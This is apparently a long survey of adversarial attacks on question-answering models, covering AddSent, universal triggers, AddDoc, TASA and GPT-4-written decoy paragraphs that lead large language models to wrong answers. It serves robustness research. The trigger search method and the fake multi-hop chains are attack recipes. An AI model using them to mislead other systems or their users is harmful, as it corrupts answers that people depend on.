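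One paragraph, for example, mentions "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales" and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give. The tempting wrong answer, the Bald Eagle Protection Act, comes from the original text rather than an inserted sentence. The correct response is to abstain.

The best of the three models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested had an F1 of 85.8 on the original SQuAD and, after training on the new questions, 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0. On SQuAD 2.0, people scored 89.5, and a system that always abstained would have scored 48.9. When models answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible wrong answer that the crowdworker had marked.

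Rajpurkar and colleagues also generated unanswerable questions automatically, using the kind of word replacement that AddSent uses. After training on these questions, the same model scored 89.6 on a test that included them, compared with 67.6 on the corresponding part of SQuAD 2.0. The models could evidently learn to spot a few fixed kinds of replacement. The handwritten questions in SQuAD 2.0 were much more varied, and included negations, impossible conditions and claims that the paragraph neither confirmed nor ruled out.

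If the guaranteed answer caused the overstability, training on SQuAD 2.0 should make models harder to distract. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained three language models on each version of the dataset, then added distractors much like those of AddOneSent to answerable questions. The table shows how many F1 points each model lost.

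| | Trained on original SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, abstention not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 24.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| RoBERTa | 21.0 | 26.8 | 16.4 |
| SpanBERT | 22.9 | 26.8 | 15.5 |

Training on SQuAD 2.0 hardly reduced the models' losses, and two of the three lost more than before, but their mistakes changed. With the original training, the distractor caused RoBERTa to switch from a right to a wrong answer on 24.5% of the questions. After training on SQuAD 2.0, this happened on only 8.0%, but on another 20.5% RoBERTa switched from the right answer to calling the question unanswerable. When Tran and colleagues removed the option to abstain, all three models lost between a fifth and a third fewer points than with the original training. Training only on questions that have an answer therefore explains part of the overstability, but most of the loss remained.

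### Changing the question instead of the paragraph

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, looked for the same weakness without adding a sentence. *Undersensitivity* is their word for what Jia and Liang call overstability. They left the paragraph alone and changed the question until it no longer had an answer there, then checked whether the model kept its old answer. To count as a success, the new question *q*′ had to make the model more confident than the original question *q* had:

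P(old answer | paragraph, *q*′) > P(old answer | paragraph, *q*)

In one paragraph, the Spanish attack Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, a large BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98%. When Welbl and colleagues replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the model gave the same answer with a probability of 99%.

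Welbl and colleagues found a successful name swap for 54.7% of the questions the model had attempted, and swapping other words for words of the same part of speech worked for up to 95%. Not all of these changes were fair. In samples of 100, they judged 84% of the name swaps to be proper questions with a different answer or none, but only 51% of the other swaps. Many of the rest were nonsense or still had the original answer.

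Even for name swaps, the rate describes a worst case. The search could make up to six replacements and try as many as 7,680 versions of a question, and only one had to succeed. So a model that ignored a name only occasionally would often fail. A much smaller search, with one replacement and 32 random candidates, still succeeded on 34% of the questions.

The same small search succeeded on 70% of questions when the model had trained on the original SQuAD. Welbl and colleagues think the difference suggests that training on unanswerable questions helps, but warn that the 70% is hard to interpret. A model that has never had the option to abstain must give some answer, and its original answer may be as good a guess as any.

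### Unfamiliar text or poor reading?

The models may have failed only because the text was unfamiliar. In SQuAD's training data, a sentence that repeats most of the question usually does contain the answer, so a model could learn from it to rely on close matches. The training data has nothing like the inserted sentence about Jeff Dean and Champ Bowl XXXIV, which resembles the question but doesn't answer it, and almost any system does worse on input unlike its training data. On this view, a low score under AddSent is better evidence about the training set than about a model's understanding.

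The objection that models had not trained on such text is strongest for meaningless strings. AddCommon misled models with common words that need not appear in the question, so word matching can't fully explain those errors. The objection is weaker for AddSent, because the crowdworkers who took the test had not trained on sentences like the one about Jeff Dean either, and a randomly chosen distractor lowered their accuracy only slightly.

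Models also made the same kind of error on ordinary text. Weissenborn and colleagues' 55 errors all came from unaltered SQuAD paragraphs, which were taken from Wikipedia and not written to mislead. One question was about the date of the record low temperature in Fresno. The paragraph gave July 8, 1905 for the record high and January 6, 1913 for the record low, and FastQA chose the 1905 date.

*Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) describes a test that separates the two explanations. It uses generated reports of imaginary football matches, each in three versions. In the first, Naomi Daniel scores from 26 metres and Amanda Collins from 23, so the answer to "Who scored the farthest goal?" is Daniel. The second changes the wording so that Daniel doesn't score, for example by saying she "almost" did, and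 the answer becomes Collins. The third omits the sentence about Daniel, so the answer is again Collins.

Schlegel and colleagues counted only the cases in which a model got both the first and the third version right. In those cases it could evidently cope with football reports and with the question. Their score is the share of these cases in which it also got the second version right:

score = (number with all three versions right) / (number with the first and third right)

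The twelve kinds of model they tested averaged 19%, while people answered 87% of a sample of the altered reports correctly. In 82% of their failures on the altered report, the models gave the original answer, Daniel in this example, as if "almost" were not there. If strange wording had confused them, their errors should have been spread over the other players.

Expressions such as "almost" occurred in 5 to 22% of the training passages, depending on the dataset, but they rarely affected the answer. A model could therefore ignore them during training with almost no loss of accuracy. Schlegel and colleagues checked 647 questions where such an expression stood near the answer, and found only one in which it changed the correct answer.

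The objection is therefore right that the models read poorly because their training data rarely required anything better, but they could learn to read better. A small BERT model that Schlegel and colleagues trained on 12,000 pairs of original and altered reports scored 98% on their measure, though some of this came from regularities in the computer-written text. Even so, the objection doesn't support the claim that high SQuAD scores showed understanding, because a model that has learned to ignore "almost" misreads the sentence, whatever the cause.

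This diagnosis may not apply to other models to the same extent. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, criticises researchers who cited Jia and Liang's result as a fact about current neural networks, because the systems Jia and Liang tested predated language models such as BERT. XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 77 under AddOneSent, compared with 50 for the ReasoNet ensemble. Schlegel and colleagues also found that larger models did better on their football reports. Scores ranged from 10% for the smallest version of the language model T5 to 27% for the two largest versions of ALBERT, another language model.

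Bowman also warns against judging a model's ability by its absolute score on a test made up of its own failures. If a model makes any errors, someone can collect enough of them to build a test on which it scores zero. The warning applies to AddAny and, to a lesser extent, to AddSent, but not to AddOneSent, whose sentences are chosen at random.

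## Could retraining or redesign make models robust?

Schlegel and colleagues trained a small BERT model on altered football reports so that it would account for the word "almost", and it did. Jia and Liang had already tried a similar approach with distractors. They ran the automatic steps of AddSent on every question in SQuAD's training set, added the altered paragraphs to the original ones, and trained BiDAF from scratch on both. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the original paragraphs only.

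Retraining helped much more against AddSent than against a variant of it. Under AddSent, the copy trained only on the original data scored an F1 of 34.8, and the retrained copy scored 70.4, less than five points below its 75.1 on unaltered paragraphs. Jia and Liang then tested both copies on *AddSentMod*, which puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". Neither change should affect a model that interprets the distractor correctly, but the retrained copy scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the other copy.

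Jia and Liang concluded that BiDAF had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers. Both rules worked in training because every distractor came last and the fake answers came from a short, fixed list, so the network didn't have to compare the names and dates in the distractor with those in the question. AddSentMod changes both the distractor's position and the fake answers, so its result can't show which rule mattered more.

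### Varying the distractors

In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) tried to remove both shortcuts from the training data. Their generator, *AddSentDiverse*, inserts each distractor at a random place in the paragraph. It also draws the fake answer at random from all the SQuAD training answers of the right type, so the fake answer to a question about a place can be any other place among those answers. Random placement keeps the sentence containing the correct answer about as likely to come first, last or in between as it was in the original data, and a model gains nothing by avoiding a particular position.

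Wang and Bansal used a stronger successor to BiDAF that ranked third among single models on SQuAD's leaderboard in January 2018. Part of its input came from ELMo, an early language model that gives a word different vectors in different sentences. They trained the model on three datasets. In the two with distractors, altered paragraphs made up 20% of the examples. The table shows F1 scores.

| Training data | Original paragraphs | AddSent (distractor at end) | Distractor at start | Distractor at random place | AddSentMod |
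|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The middle row shows the effect of each shortcut separately. Moving the distractor from the end to the start lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1, so most of the model's apparent robustness depended on position. The model trained on AddSentDiverse scored about the same wherever the distractor was placed.

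Other experiments changed one property of the training distractors at a time. A model trained with distractors at the start scored 79.8 when the test distractors were also at the start, but 60.2 when they were at the end. Training with distractors in the middle gave about 74 to 75 on both tests, and random placement gave 76 to 77. The choice of fake answers mattered less. A model trained with a fixed list of fake answers lost 3.7 points when the test used unfamiliar ones, while a model trained with varied fake answers lost 0.4.

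Even with varied training, the network had no direct information about which words were opposites, and antonyms such as "domestic" and "foreign" tend to have similar vectors. Wang and Bansal therefore used WordNet to add two numbers to each word's input, showing whether the other text (the question or the paragraph) contains a synonym or an antonym of that word. This raised the score under AddSent from 77.0 to 78.9, and the score on original paragraphs from 83.5 to 84.5. They argue that the extra numbers make a model more robust only with adversarial training, because a model trained on ordinary SQuAD gets too little practice in using them. Their results don't support this, since the gain under AddSent was about two points with or without adversarial training.

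About 64% of the remaining errors were on questions that the final model also got wrong without a distractor, and only a third of its wrong answers came from the distractor. This is much better than Jia and Liang's result, but the distractors in both training and testing were made by the same procedure, which swapped names, numbers and antonyms and fitted the result into a set of sentence patterns. The model may have learned to recognise distractors made this way, as later models learned to recognise Rajpurkar and colleagues' automatically altered questions.

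### A gap in the data or a weakness in the model?

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell whether a model fails an adversarial test because it can't do the task or because its training data never required it to. They take a model trained on the original data, fine-tune it on a small number of adversarial examples, and retest it on unseen examples of both kinds.

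If the model now does well on both tests, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score moves, the problem is probably the model, because it can't adapt even after some exposure to the new examples. A fall in the original score is harder to interpret. It means the new examples pull the model away from what it learned before, perhaps because they contain a shortcut of their own.

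Liu and colleagues found all three patterns in a related task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the meaningless phrase "and true is true" to the second sentence lowered their models' accuracy, but for one model, training on 100 such examples closed over 90% of the gap with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. Spelling errors remained a problem after further training, even for a version of that model that also processed words letter by letter. On a test of numerical reasoning, training on a small number of examples closed the whole gap but lowered the original score. The models had probably not learned arithmetic from so few examples, since Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules, based on whether the sentences contained "more than" or "less than", gave the right answer on 82% of that test.

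The results on Adversarial SQuAD followed the same pattern as those on the numerical test. Training BiDAF on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap, but its score on original paragraphs fell by about 7%. QANet's results were similar. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models had again learned to avoid the last sentence. That would explain the drop, since the last sentence of an ordinary SQuAD paragraph sometimes contains the answer.

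Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF lost only 0.7 points on original paragraphs. The difference from Liu and colleagues' result may be due to the models' final training data. Jia and Liang trained theirs on original and altered paragraphs together, so a rule that always discarded the last sentence would have caused errors in training. Liu and colleagues continued training on adversarial examples alone.

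Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested the suspicion about position by shuffling the sentences of each paragraph, including the distractor. They used the small version of ELECTRA, a language model from 2020. Further training on 700 randomly chosen examples raised its F1 by 10.3 points when the distractor was in its usual place at the end, but by only 4.9 when the sentences were shuffled. Training instead on the 500 examples on which the model's answers had varied most during a trial run of training raised F1 by 12.4 and 7.0 points, respectively.

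These gains are probably overstated, because Chen and Tanrikulu took their training examples from the same 1,787 entries they tested on. The comparison between the two orders is more reliable, since both tests contain the same questions. It suggests that about half of the improvement from random examples depended on position.

Inoculation doesn't settle the question for adversarial SQuAD, because the examples used to fine-tune the model contain a shortcut. Wang and Bansal removed the shortcut, and a network similar in design to BiDAF then gained about 35 points under AddSent and lost about one on ordinary paragraphs. For this kind of distractor, at least, the main obstacle to robustness was the original training data.

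### Redesigning the reader

Other researchers changed the model and kept the original training data. The component that Jia and Liang thought might explain the Mnemonic Readers' lead is called *self-alignment*, a form of what others call self-attention. For each word in the paragraph, it computes a weight for every other word and forms a weighted average of their vectors:

information added to word *i* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ × (vector of word *j*), where the weights *w*ᵢⱼ add up to 1

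The vector for "Elway" can in this way take in "age 38" and "Super Bowl XXXIII" from further along the paragraph.

*Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2017) describes a successor that compares the question and the paragraph in several rounds, with a mechanism meant to keep the rounds from concentrating on the same words or missing relevant ones. The model beat earlier systems by more than six points on both adversarial sets, scoring 58.5 on AddSent and 67.0 on AddOneSent.

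Self-alignment can't be the whole explanation, though. Two other networks from 2017, FusionNet and SAN, also relate each word of the paragraph to all the others, but they scored only 51.4 and 46.6 under AddSent. Wang and Bansal's network had self-attention too, and before retraining it scored 42.5, lower than the original Mnemonic Reader.

Wang and Jiang (2018), in *Explicit Utilization of General Knowledge in Machine Reading Comprehension*, gave their model outside knowledge about words. The model, called Knowledge Aided Reader (KAR), looks up chains of relations in WordNet and treats two words as connected if a chain of at most three links joins them. For example, "keratin" is connected to "parrot" because keratin is a substance in feathers, a feather is part of a bird, and a parrot is a kind of bird. KAR uses these connections when it compares the question with the paragraph, and also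 in self-attention, where each word draws information only from the words connected to it.

Adding knowledge helped KAR only up to a point. It scored 82.8 on ordinary SQuAD with no links allowed, when only synonyms counted as connected. The score rose to 84.9 with three links, then fell to 83.8 with five as more of the connections became irrelevant.

KAR scored 60.1 under AddSent and 72.3 under AddOneSent. When Wang and Jiang replaced its knowledge-based components with standard ones, it lost 7.8 and 9.1 points on these tests. It also lost 4.2 points on ordinary paragraphs, so about half of the components' benefit came from better general reading comprehension and the rest was specific to distractors.

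Zhou and colleagues applied outside knowledge at the last step, when the model chooses an answer. Their method compares the question with the sentence that contains each candidate answer. Suppose the question asks for America's largest city in the 1780s, and a sentence says that New York has been the largest since the 1790s. The two dates don't match, so the method lowers the probability of "New York". In symbols, it multiplies the model's own probability *p* by a factor that depends on how well the names, other words and verbs agree:

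final probability ∝ *p*(answer) × exp(*C* × Σ λₖ *f*ₖ)

Each *f*ₖ is positive for a match and negative for a mismatch, and *C* and the λₖ set how much these scores count.

One study looked for a way to reduce overstability without making models oversensitive, and found that retraining alone can fail to do this. The researchers trained the base version of BERT only on examples in which an alteration changed the meaning, from AddSent and SQuAD 2.0, and tested it on harmless paraphrases. Its F1 was 26.4, compared with 73.1 after ordinary training. The drop may be partly due to abstention, since the training data included unanswerable questions and most of the models learned to favour "unanswerable". With a linguistic comparison added, the same training gave an F1 of 66.1 on paraphrases and raised the score on meaning-changing examples from 77.8 to 86.1.

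The method depends on identifying the right words to compare. In 59 of 100 errors that Zhou and colleagues examined, the software missed important words or failed to recognise a phrase such as "15 June 1520" as a unit. In another 12, it found the right pair but got the relationship between them wrong.

### How much did pretraining help?

Language models trained on large amounts of text improved reading in general, but at first they did little for robustness. RaSoR, one of Jia and Liang's sixteen systems, scored 76.2 on original paragraphs and 39.5 under AddSent. A later version, which took some of its word vectors from a language model, scored 84.0 and 47.0. Both scores rose by about eight points, so the gap between them stayed at about 37.

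BERT narrowed the gap. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019) measured an F1 of 61.0 under AddSent for a single large BERT model, almost the same as for the BERT-based ensemble in Jia's dissertation. The table compares the single model with earlier systems, none of which had trained on distractors.

| System | Original paragraphs | AddOneSent | AddSent | Points lost under AddSent |
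|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Jia and Liang's sixteen | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 | 39.0 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 | 31.9 |
| SAN | 84.1 | 56.5 | 46.6 | 37.5 |
| RaSoR with language-model vectors | 84.0 | 57.0 | 47.0 | 37.0 |
| FusionNet | 83.6 | 60.7 | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader | 86.3 | 67.0 | 58.5 | 27.8 |
| KAR | 84.9 | 72.3 | 60.1 | 24.8 |
| BERT | 91.4 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 30.4 |

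BERT scored 6.5 points higher than KAR on ordinary SQuAD paragraphs. With a distractor added, its lead shrank to less than one point under AddSent, and it scored slightly lower than KAR under AddOneSent.

Yang and colleagues also tried a form of adversarial training borrowed from image recognition. It alters the vectors that represent the words and leaves the text unchanged. If *x* stands for these vectors and *g* is the direction in which a small change increases the model's error fastest, the altered input is

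*x*′ = *x* + ε × *g* / ‖*g*‖

where ε is a small number that sets the size of the change. The model then trains on both *x* and *x*′ with the same correct answer. The best version, which also made use of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, raised BERT's score from 91.4 to 92.4 on original paragraphs and from 61.0 to 63.5 under AddSent. By Yang and colleagues' calculation, this removed about 13% of the errors on original paragraphs but only 6% of those under AddSent.

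The small effect makes sense because training a model to keep its answer when the vectors shift slightly addresses oversensitivity, whereas AddSent exploits overstability.

ELECTRA shows a similar weakness. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, trained the 110-million-parameter base version on ordinary SQuAD. It answered 85.46% of questions exactly right on the original paragraphs and 68.90% on AddSent. The 14-million-parameter small version scored 78.16% and 53.99%.

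The larger model's gap of 16.6 points is smaller than the losses reported in 2017, but the test was probably easier. Part of their error analysis covers 3,560 examples, the same number as the AddSent portion of the public copy on Hugging Face. That copy counts each version of a question separately, whereas Jia and Liang counted only the version on which the model did worst. If 1,000 of the examples are unaltered originals and the model got its usual 85.46% of them right, it got only about 62% of the altered examples right.

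Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh then trained the model further on a mixture of SQuAD and AddSent examples, with an added penalty for preferring a wrong name or date of the same type as the answer. They reported 90.73% on SQuAD and 89.89% on AddSent, an almost complete recovery. But the model may well have trained on questions it was later tested on. The SQuAD part of the mixture contained 10,570 examples. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SQuAD*, that is exactly the size of the development set, while the training set has 87,599. Jia and Liang took the questions for AddSent from the development set.

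The AddSent part of the mixture raises a similar doubt. It had 1,779 examples, almost exactly half of AddSent's 3,560. If the other half served as the test, many questions would have appeared in both training and test in different versions, with the same paragraph and the same correct answer. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh describe no check for either kind of overlap. However, training on such a mixture lowered the small model's SQuAD score from 78.16% to 62.85%, which is evidence against overlap because training on the test questions should have raised the score. Until the experiment is repeated on separate questions, the recovery is weaker evidence for retraining than Wang and Bansal's smaller gains.

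## How were the attacks extended, and do large language models still fall for them?

AddSent adds a single sentence to one paragraph at a time and leaves the sentence containing the answer unchanged. Later attacks removed these limits. One used the same string of words against every question of a given type, another added whole documents, and another reworded the answer sentence as well. Large language models mostly ignore the kind of distracting document that misled earlier networks, but they do worse when fake documents lead step by step to a wrong answer. Models from 2026 resist such documents better than those from 2024, though some of that resistance probably comes from memory.

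### One string for every question

AddAny searched for a new string of words for each question. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a single string, which they call a *universal trigger*, that would make a model give the same wrong answer to as many questions as possible. For SQuAD's "why" questions, they chose the target answer "to kill american people", a phrase that never occurs in the dataset, and their search produced the trigger "why how; known because: to kill american people." With this trigger in front of the paragraph, BiDAF answered 31.6% of "why" questions with exactly "to kill american people".

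The search fixes the lure and fills the other positions with the word "the". It then replaces these words one at a time to find

the string *t* that minimises the average of loss(*f*(*t* + *p*, *q*), lure)

over many paragraphs *p* and questions *q*. The loss is small when the model gives the lure a high probability. Trying every word in the vocabulary on every question would take too long, so the program estimates the effect of each replacement from the model's gradient. If *e* is the vector of the current word, *e*′ the vector of a candidate and *g* the gradient of the average loss, then

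change in loss ≈ (*e*′ − *e*) · *g*

The program tests only the most promising candidates on actual questions. It needs full access to a model's inner workings, but only once. Afterwards, anyone can paste the trigger into a web page without running the model.

The triggers for other question types succeeded more often. BiDAF answered "donald trump" to 48.3% of "who" questions, "january 2014" to 44.0% of "when" questions and "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions. The same triggers also worked on models that Wallace and colleagues had not used in the search, with success rates of 9 to 22% on QANet and 4 to 50% on a version of BiDAF with ELMo vectors. Much of the effect came from the words surrounding the target answer, since the "who" trigger still succeeded on 40.8% of questions when "jeff dean" replaced "donald trump".

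A trigger can't work quite as AddSent does, because it can't repeat the specific words of a question it was not made for. Wallace and colleagues traced its effect mainly to the type of answer. When they cut each question down to its question word, such as "when?", the triggers succeeded on every "who", "when" and "where" question and on 96% of "why" questions. The rest of the question was therefore the model's only protection, and it was often not enough. Words that often appear near an answer, such as "because", were not enough by themselves. The best of 20 random strings of such words did only slightly better than the lure alone.

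Like AddAny's strings, the triggers would hardly mislead a person. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which looks for more natural wording, notes that simple heuristics can detect such ungrammatical strings.

### Whole documents for questions with two steps

A *multi-hop question* requires combining facts from two or more documents. The dataset HotpotQA contains about 113,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia articles. In its standard form, the model receives ten documents. Two contain the necessary facts, and the other eight are distractors that a search selected for their similarity to the question.

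One question asks what title the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted to give the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel in 1992. One document identifies his father as Peter Schmeichel, and another says Peter was voted the World's Best Goalkeeper. But if only one document mentions a 1992 IFFHS vote, a model can find the answer without knowing who the father is. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) sampled 50 questions in which one document leads to the other and found such a shortcut in 26.

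Their attack, *AddDoc*, makes the shortcut lead to a wrong answer as well as the right one. Suppose the question is about the location of the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. One document says that he worked for Tata Consultancy Services, and the other says that the company is based in Mumbai.

AddDoc copies the second document and replaces "Mumbai" with "Delhi", a nearby word in GloVe. That change alone would make the copy contradict the correct answer, so AddDoc also replaces the company's name with the title of a randomly chosen article, "Valencia Street Circuit", which is about a Spanish motor-racing track. The result describes an Indian technology company called Valencia Street Circuit Limited, headquartered in Delhi. It is false but out of scope, because nothing connects Warrier with that company. Jiang and Bansal checked 50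 sampled cases and found no contradiction with the correct answer.

A title that appeared only in the fake document could reveal that it was fake, so AddDoc adds another document containing the same title. Each added document replaces one of the eight ordinary distractors. The table shows exact-match percentages for four networks after ordinary training and after retraining on a mixture that included AddDoc examples.

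| Network | Ordinary training: original | Ordinary training: AddDoc | Retrained: original | Retrained: AddDoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 42.3 | 26.7 | 41.6 | 37.7 |
| One-step, also marks the evidence | 43.1 | 34.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Two-step | 47.7 | 34.7 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-step, also marks the evidence | 46.4 | 32.3 | 47.1 | 46.9 |

The one-step network, which resembles BiDAF, lost more than a third of its correct answers. In 96.3% of its new errors, the answer included text from an added document. The averages understate the effect, because about a fifth of the questions compare two things and AddDoc leaves those unaltered.

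Two changes made the networks more robust without any AddDoc examples. The first was training the one-step network to mark the sentences that contain the necessary facts, so that it had to find the first step as well as the answer. The second was using a network that reads the question twice, so that it can focus first on "father of Kasper Schmeichel" and then on the vote. Retraining on AddDoc examples helped more, and almost closed the gap for networks that also marked those sentences. But as with Wang and Bansal's results, the same procedure had produced the distractors for training and testing.

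### Rewording the answer and adding a decoy

AddSent and AddDoc leave the gold context unchanged, so the distractor competes with a sentence that often matches the question well. In *TASA*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) weakened that match too. They first measured which words shared by the question and the answer sentence mattered to BERT on SQuAD. For the question "In what city is the Moscone Center located?", they reduced the answer sentence to "Was located San Francisco", which keeps the answer and the shared words other than names. Across the dataset, this kind of change lowered BERT's F1 score of 88.2 by only 1.8 points. Removing the shared words that aren't names and keeping the rest lowered it by 16.7 points, whereas removing the shared names lowered it by just 4.2. BERT therefore relied more on words like "located" than on the name that identifies the place.

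The attack first takes the words that the answer sentence shares with the question and replaces them with synonyms, for example turning "investigated" into "looked into", so that the sentence matches the question less well. It then adds a decoy at the end of the paragraph, a copy of the original sentence that keeps the shared words but changes the names and the answer, so that "Tesla investigated" might become "Charlie investigated". At each stage, the attack keeps the versions that most reduce the model's probability for the correct answer.

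On SQuAD, the synonym and decoy edits together lowered BERT's F1 from 88.2 to 50.9, compared with 64.6 on the public copy of AddSent. Synonyms alone lowered it to 67.7 and the decoy alone to 70.9, so the effects of the two edits roughly add up. Together, the edits also lowered BERT's F1 from 75.7 to 39.1 on HotpotQA, and that of the larger SpanBERT from 94.0 to 65.5 on SQuAD.

Rewording the answer sentence can change what it means. Judges found that the original answer still held in only 79% of a sample of 150 altered paragraphs. Even if BERT had scored zero on the other 21%, that would explain only about 18 of the 37 points it lost. The judges were probably too strict or made mistakes, since they found that the answer still held in only 86% of paragraphs from a rival attack that adds a sentence and leaves the original text alone.

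Another approach leaves the paragraph unaltered and has people write harder questions. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) built the dataset now known as AdversarialQA by having crowdworkers write questions, mark the answers and see how a model responded. They kept a question only if the model's answer had an F1 score of at most 40% against the worker's. They collected 12,000 questions against each of three models: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa.

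Such questions show that a model can fail, but not why, because they may require a comparison, background knowledge or the recognition of a paraphrase. A distractor, by contrast, changes one thing in a text that the model could already handle. The scores are also low partly because the questions were selected because a model got them wrong. A second copy of BERT, trained on the same data from a different random start, gave the exact answer to 19% of the questions that the first copy had got wrong. The questions also became easier as models improved. After training on SQuAD and all three new sets, RoBERTa scored 74.1 on the questions written against BiDAF, not far below the human score of 78.5.

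### AddDoc on large language models

The models discussed so far were all trained on the dataset used to test them or on a similar one. Large language models can instead answer from instructions and a few examples in the prompt, so they haven't necessarily learned a particular dataset's shortcuts. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave 2,000 AddDoc examples to three such models. F1 rose from 50.3 to 51.7 for Llama-2-13B and from 53.9 to 54.6 for Llama-2-70B, and stayed at 58.0 for Mixtral.

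Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that these models rely less on simple word overlap, which is plausible. An AddDoc document is also isolated, since nothing links "Valencia Street Circuit Limited" to Sachin Warrier. The fake documents may still have distracted the models, because the result shows only that they did no more harm than the ordinary distractors they replaced, which can do considerable harm themselves. In *Bactrainus* (2025), the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 lost 17 and 21 F1 points on HotpotQA when they received all the supplied paragraphs instead of only the necessary sentences.

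The newer models also still took shortcuts. Bhuiya and colleagues used a set of HotpotQA questions that other researchers had split into their two steps. Llama-2-13B got at least one step wrong in about a fifth of the questions it answered correctly. For earlier models trained on HotpotQA, the proportion was close to half.

### A complete chain to the wrong answer

Bhuiya and colleagues therefore designed distractors that connect with the question and with each other. In one example, the question is how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice-hockey team, played their home games. Answering it takes two steps, each using a different document. The first document identifies the arena as the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, and the second gives its capacity as 4,000, with 3,677 seats.

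To build the wrong chain, a program looks for a detail in the question that it can change without making the question nonsensical. Here it picks "home", and a language model supplies "playoff" as a replacement. If the detail is a name, GPT-4 invents another of the same type. GPT-4 then makes up answers to the two altered steps and writes a paragraph around each. In the first fake paragraph, the Maineiacs played their playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and in the second, the arena holds 4,500 spectators. These paragraphs replace two of the ordinary distractors.

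AddDoc would have copied the article on the Colisée, changed the number and given it an unrelated title. A model could reject that document because it had no connection with the team. The new version links the Maineiacs to the Maple Leaf Arena and the arena to 4,500. Only the word "home" rules out this chain, so a model can carry out both steps and still reach the wrong answer.

The difference can be slight, even to a human reader. For example, hockey teams usually play some playoff games at home, so a reader might reasonably wonder whether the Maple Leaf Arena was a second home arena. Bhuiya and colleagues checked for contradictions by hand. They checked 100 of the 547 examples with a changed name and found none, and they discarded 13 of the 132 examples with another kind of change.

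They also gave 49 questions to five people, who saw only the relevant sentences and chose from four or five answers. On average, the participants got 70.6% right, and at least one of them was right on 95.9% of the questions. The average is low partly because anyone who reported a contradiction was marked wrong. But they didn't test people without the fake paragraphs for comparison, so this test is weaker evidence about fairness than Jia and Liang's.

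The fake paragraphs lowered every model's score. The table shows how many F1 points each model lost when the fake paragraphs formed a complete chain, when they covered both steps but came from different chains, and when they covered only the second step. Longformer, an older type of language model, had been trained on HotpotQA.

| Model | Original F1 | F1 with fake paragraphs | Loss, complete chain | Loss, different chains | Loss, second step only |
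|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| Mixtral | 68.1 | 48.4 | 21 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 24 | 25 | 16 |
| Longformer | 82.1 | 62.2 | 18 | 23 | 24 |

Adding more fake paragraphs lowered scores further. With four, GPT-3.5's score fell from 78.5 to 43.1. Bhuiya and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 250 questions. Its score fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fake paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four, even though GPT-4 had written them itself. Sampling several lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer reduced Llama-2-13B's loss only from 19 points to 16.

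Longformer's results fit the older explanation. It performed worst with paragraphs about the second step, which share the most words with the sentence containing the answer. Llama 2 and Mixtral performed worse with a complete chain than with the same number of disconnected paragraphs, which suggests that they do follow links between documents and can follow them to a wrong answer. GPT-3.5's performance, by contrast, dropped slightly more when the paragraphs came from different chains.

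The chain can't be the whole explanation either, because paragraphs for the second step alone, the closest equivalent to AddDoc, still lower the large language models' scores by 8 to 16 points. Unlike AddDoc's documents, these paragraphs are fluent and start from a slightly altered version of the actual question. The common weakness seems to be that a model finds text that matches most of the question and overlooks the one detail that doesn't fit. Mistaking playoff games for home games is still overstability, but it requires a model to understand much more of the text than BiDAF needed to in order to confuse Champ Bowl XXXIV with Super Bowl XXXIII.

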